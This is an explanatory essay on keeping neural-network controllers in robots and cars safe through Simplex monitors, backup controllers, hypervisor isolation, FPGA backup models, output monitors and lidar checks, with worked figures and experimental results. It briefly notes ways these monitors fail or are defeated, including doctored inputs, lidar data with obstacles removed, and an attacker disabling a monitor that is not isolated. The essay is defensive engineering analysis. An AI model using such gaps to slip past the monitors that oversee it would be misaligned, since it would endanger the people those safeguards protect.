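None of the recall categories used by Lee and colleagues is specific to attacks. Medical devices have been recalled over security flaws, but the best-known of these recalls concern ordinary software. In 2019, Medtronic recalled some older insulin pumps because a person nearby could connect to them wirelessly and change the dose. The FDA knew of no patient harmed this way. Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also covers threats to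 the model itself, such as manipulated training data and inputs altered to produce a wrong result.

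## Experiments with monitors, backup controllers and isolation

The eye-screening system in Thailand rejected poor images and referred those patients to a specialist. A car or a robot needs a similar safeguard, but there is no time to consult a person, so other software must decide whether to use the network's output. Engineers who treat the network as untrusted assume that some of its answers will be wrong, late or manipulated, and design the rest of the machine so that these answers do no harm.

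### How a Simplex architecture works

Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994, long before today's neural networks, so that engineers could safely try out new control software on a critical machine. It combines a capable controller, here the network, with a simple one that engineers can analyse with conventional mathematics. A monitor decides many times a second which of the two commands the motors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller need not do everything the capable one does. A delivery robot's simple controller, for example, may only have to stop the robot safely.

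The monitor has to switch from the network to the simple controller while that controller can still stabilize the machine. The states from which it can do so form the controller's region of attraction. The network stays in control inside this region, and the monitor switches when the machine reaches the edge.

Suppose a motor balances a pole. The simple controller can recover the pole from a tilt of up to 10 degrees if the pole is not moving, or from a speed of up to 100 degrees per second if it is upright (invented figures). To cover combinations of the two, the monitor can calculate an index,

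(tilt / 10)² + (speed / 100)²,

and switch when it reaches 1. A tilt of 6 degrees contributes 0.36 and a speed of 80 degrees per second contributes 0.64. The pole could recover from either one alone, but together they put it at the limit.

If the network regained control as soon as the index fell below 1, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. To prevent this, engineers set a lower threshold for returning control to the network. Nesti and colleagues use 0.1 in their pendulum experiment. Because the index is a sum of squares, a threshold of 0.1 is about 32% of the way from upright to the edge. A motionless pole in the example would have to be within 3.2 degrees of upright before the network regained control.

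For most machines nobody knows the exact region, so engineers calculate a smaller one that should lie inside it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that if the calculated region is too large, the monitor may switch too late, and if it is too small, the monitor switches needlessly early and the machine performs worse. Their design uses several simple controllers and adapts the region to current conditions. On a mobile robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the control period.

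The two main alternatives to switching are safety filters and blending controllers. A safety filter changes the network's command as little as necessary, but it may have to solve an optimisation problem each time, and it is hard to guarantee that the filter will finish before the deadline. A blending controller mixes the network's command with the simple controller's. If the network steers left around a pillar and the simple controller steers right, the mixed command may steer straight into it.

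### How far ahead the monitor must act

For a robot approaching an obstacle, the edge of the region is a distance. Suppose the robot moves at 5 m/s, needs 0.1 seconds to detect the obstacle and switch, and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, it needs

v × t + v² / 2a = 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 metres.

At 5 m/s, the monitor must therefore act at least 5.5 metres before the obstacle. Doubling the speed to 10 m/s nearly quadruples this distance, to 21 metres. A longer delay matters less in this example, since switching in 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 at 5 m/s adds only 2 metres.

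The formula also gives the highest safe speed for a given free distance, which is about 2.9 m/s for 2 metres. A protected robot therefore has to drive slowly in a crowded corridor, however good its network is.

### A pendulum with two operating systems

Nesti and colleagues tested their architecture on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a freely swinging pole at its end. The controller moves the arm to keep the pole upright. This is a demanding test of timing because the pole falls quickly.

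Everything ran on one chip with four processor cores. Accelerat's hypervisor, CLARE, gave three cores to a partition that ran the network on Linux. The fourth core ran the simple controller and the monitor on Erika3, a real-time operating system. The Linux partition had no direct access to the sensors or the motor. Every 4 milliseconds, the real-time partition measured the angles, sent the pendulum's state to Linux and read the network's latest command. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated an index like the one above from two angles and two speeds. It also checked whether a fresh command had arrived, so it could detect a late command as well as a falling pole.

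When the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which brought the pole back close to upright, and the network then resumed. The researchers show one example of this and do not say how many pushes they tried. They do not report a measured switching time, but with these task periods it should be at most about 10 milliseconds.

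The complete exchange between the partitions, including inference, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, so the longest left only 0.02 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control period. By the same calculation as for the bench tests, up to about 3 runs in 10,000 could take longer than 3.98 milliseconds. Since 10,000 control periods last 40 seconds, that would be up to about one every 13 seconds. The check for fresh commands exists for such cases, but the researchers report no test in which they deliberately delayed the network.

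The monitor checks only the current state, so a bad command could in theory push the pole beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues recommend predicting the state one step ahead, but they left this out because time was short and their calculated region was cautious, and they say the problem never occurred. To test the region, they simulated states along its edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found none from which the simple controller failed. They acknowledge that such sampling is not a guarantee.

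### A rover in a corridor

The second machine was a small four-wheeled rover that drove through a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Its lidar measured the distance ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. The network used these three distances to choose a speed and a direction, and the monitor used them to define three zones. The speed limit was 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone the rover had to stop, and a person had to confirm before the network could drive again.

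| Fault introduced | Result |
|---|---|
| Constant command near the top speed of 3 m/s, towards a wall | Slowed zone by zone, no collision |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | Stop triggered within 100 ms |
| Simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands | Speed limited near walls, course completed without a stop |

In normal driving, the network never commanded more than 1 m/s, so only the inner zone could affect it. During the simulated attack, the speed limits kept the rover from hitting the walls, but it weaved from side to side, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training.

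The rover experiment is weaker evidence for isolation than the pendulum experiment. Its attack was a multiplier that the researchers had built into the software themselves, and they concede that it may not count as a proper cyber-attack. They did not try to break out of the network's partition, which a hypervisor should prevent. The protected partition also ran a minimal version of Linux without internet access, and the same laboratory considers Linux unsuitable for certifying such software.

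Both networks were tiny. The pendulum's had 769 parameters, and the rover's had roughly 10,700, judging by its description. They ran on ordinary processor cores, and the rover used its camera only to detect a code that marked the end of the course. Neither experiment included a large camera network on an accelerator, the setup that caused most of the timing problems in the bench measurements.

A single chip saves space, weight and power compared with two separate computers, but both partitions depend on it. If its power supply fails, the machine loses the neural network and the backup controller at once.

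### A small model for late answers

A simple controller can stop a robot when the neural network is late, but it cannot identify what is in the image for the planner. In *Deadline-Guarded Edge Inference with FPGA Preemption*, Chen, Chen and colleagues keep a smaller network ready on an FPGA to supply that information.

The computer sends each image to the GPU and the FPGA at the same time. The GPU starts running the main network, while the FPGA stores the image and waits. When the main network reaches a chosen layer, a small program uses the elapsed time, and in some versions the state of the hardware, to predict when the network will finish. If the predicted time is after the deadline, the program cancels the GPU's run and starts the small network on the FPGA.

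An early forecast leaves more time for the backup but is less reliable. With a deadline of 16 milliseconds, a forecast after 3.3 milliseconds leaves enough time for an 8-bit copy of the main network that is almost as accurate. A forecast after 11.6 milliseconds leaves time only for a much smaller model, which classifies 67.8% of images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the main network. The later forecast still gave the better overall result because it was right more often.

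| Main network | Deadline (ms) | Late without backup | Late with backup | Backup's accuracy relative to main network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 10% | 0.5% | 89% |
| Faster R-CNN | 111 | 15% | 1.7% | 90% |
| PointPillars | 180 | 20% | 1.0% | 87% |

The researchers chose deadlines that the main networks would miss 10 to 20% of the time, so the reductions are more informative than the rates. Even a rate of 0.5% means a late answer about every three seconds at 60 images a second. The FPGA's timing is very steady, but the forecast can be wrong, so the combined system has no proven upper bound on its response time. When three main networks shared one FPGA, it was sometimes busy with another backup, and about 14% of the attempts to start ResNet-50's backup failed.

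A simpler option is to run a small network all the time. In the same tests, ResNet-18 missed no deadlines and classified 70% of images correctly. ResNet-50 with the backup system gave a correct answer on time for 74 to 75.6% of images. Because the backup system needs an extra chip and still gives some late answers, a safety engineer might reasonably prefer the small network.

### A monitor for pedestrians who vanish

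The monitors described so far check the machine's state or the clock. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a system whose monitors check the network's output instead. A silent failure is a confident wrong answer with no error message. FAME turns a written safety rule into a small program that checks for violations. In the paper's test, the rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

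The monitor was tested in a driving simulator with YOLOv4, an object detector. In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. Another 100 runs included rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the detector failed in 31 of them. The monitor flagged 29 of these failures. In one, a low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking nearby had disappeared without leaving the area.

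With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6% of ordinary runs. If each run lasted one minute, that would be about two false alarms an hour.

The test is also partly circular, because the researchers used the same rule to define a failure and to detect it. The two missed failures are more informative. In both, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a "statue", and the rule did not cover this. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must not label a real pedestrian a statue, but the monitor could apply it only if it knew who was really a pedestrian, and that information is available in a simulator but not on the road.

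Such a monitor can therefore detect when a network's outputs contradict each other, but not when they are consistently wrong. In Tempe, Uber's software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, so FAME's rule would not have applied to her. A rule against frequent label changes would probably have raised an alarm seconds before the impact.

Yang and Wang also hope that such a monitor can ease certification, and suggest pairing a network that has an ASIL D task with a monitor that meets only ASIL B. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts at ASIL B, but then the network must meet ASIL B as well. If the network can meet only ordinary quality standards, the monitor must meet ASIL D itself.

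### Giving the monitor its own sensor

The pendulum's monitor and the battery monitor that Skoglund and colleagues describe both rely on direct measurements. A monitor needs another source of information to detect a pedestrian whom the camera network has missed.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, use a lidar and a conventional algorithm that detects whether something is in the way, but not what it is. Sha, who pioneered the Simplex architecture, is a co-author. Their later paper, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), gives the condition under which detection is guaranteed. An obstacle at distance x must have a height of at least

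k × x + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k is 0.01 and b is 10 centimetres (invented figures), the guarantee at 20 metres covers obstacles at least 30 centimetres high. A car that starts braking at 8 m/s² after 0.1 seconds can stop within 20 metres from about 62 km/h. At higher speeds it must detect obstacles further away, where the guarantee covers only taller ones. Someone lying on the road might not be tall enough.

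Because this monitor ignores labels, it would stop the car for a pedestrian whom the camera network had labelled a statue. But its only response is a full stop. Bansal and colleagues write that this can make the car perform much worse even when the network makes no mistakes. In their new design, the monitor first reports which limit the driving software's plan violates and requests another plan. It stops the car only if the new plan is also unsafe.

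The new design also lets the monitor use lane boundaries detected by a neural network, provided that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. This condition may be hard to meet. If both networks use the same camera, a low sun could mislead them at once, even though neither receives data from the other. An attacker who removes obstacles from the lidar data, as Sato and colleagues did, would disable the monitor directly.

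### When stopping is dangerous

A Simplex architecture is only as safe as its simple controller. Upright is always the right position for the pendulum. Stopping is usually right for a slow rover in a corridor, but not for a car on a motorway. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the front one brakes for a false alarm. If the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later, the gap must be at least 30 metres to avoid a collision.

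A more complicated fallback can also do harm, as Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre did in San Francisco. The simple controller needs information about the car's surroundings to choose correctly between stopping, slowing down and pulling over. That makes it depend on perception again, which its designers wanted to avoid.

Frequent stops can also prevent a safe machine from doing its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors for driving focus on local safety, such as avoiding collisions, and not on whether the vehicle can still complete its task. A taxi that stops for every shadow it can't identify could pass all these checks and still fail to reach its passenger.

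### Networks that vote

How much voting helps depends on how often the networks make the same mistake. Suppose three networks each miss 1% of pedestrians and the majority decides. If their misses are independent, at least two of them miss the same person with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%,

or about once in 3,400 pedestrians. Now suppose that a fifth of each network's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a costume absent from all their training data. The majority then misses about 0.22%, or one pedestrian in 460. Voting still helps, but it makes the system about five times better than a single network, not 34 times.

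Because of such shared faults, Bansal and colleagues prefer to combine different algorithms or sensors. A lidar and a camera network are less likely to miss the same person than two camera networks trained on similar images, although heavy fog can impair both lidar and cameras.

Voting can also help with timing, although the extra networks compete for the accelerator. Two matching answers make a majority, so the system need not wait for one late network.

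### Repairs and their costs

| Protection | What it repairs | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex monitor and simple controller | Safety and late commands, within a measurable safe region | Hazards the monitor's sensors miss | Early switching, lower speeds |
| Hypervisor | Security and timing of the protected partition | Stickers and other doctored inputs | One of four cores (pendulum), two of four (rover) |
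| Small backup model on an FPGA | Most timing failures | Wrong answers | Extra chip, 10 to 13% lower relative accuracy when the backup answers |
| FAME | Safety, when the network is inconsistent | Consistent wrong labels | Under 0.1% of the detector's processor time, plus any needless stops |
| Lidar obstacle monitor | Safety, including many camera attacks | Low or distant objects, lidar attacks | Extra sensor, frequent full stops |
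| Voting networks | Part of safety | Mistakes the networks share | About three times the computation |

Isolation and monitoring work best together. A hypervisor without a monitor would pass on a dangerous command from the neural network, and an attacker who took over Linux could switch off a monitor that was not isolated. Using both still does not protect a pedestrian whom neither the neural network nor the monitor detects.

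The table also omits the engineering work. On the rover, each sensor and network connection needed a port that belonged to only one partition, and Nesti and colleagues had to revise the division step by step. ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and the link between the partitions took several attempts to get right. This extra software can have its own faults, and the rover's monitor and emergency stop depended on it.
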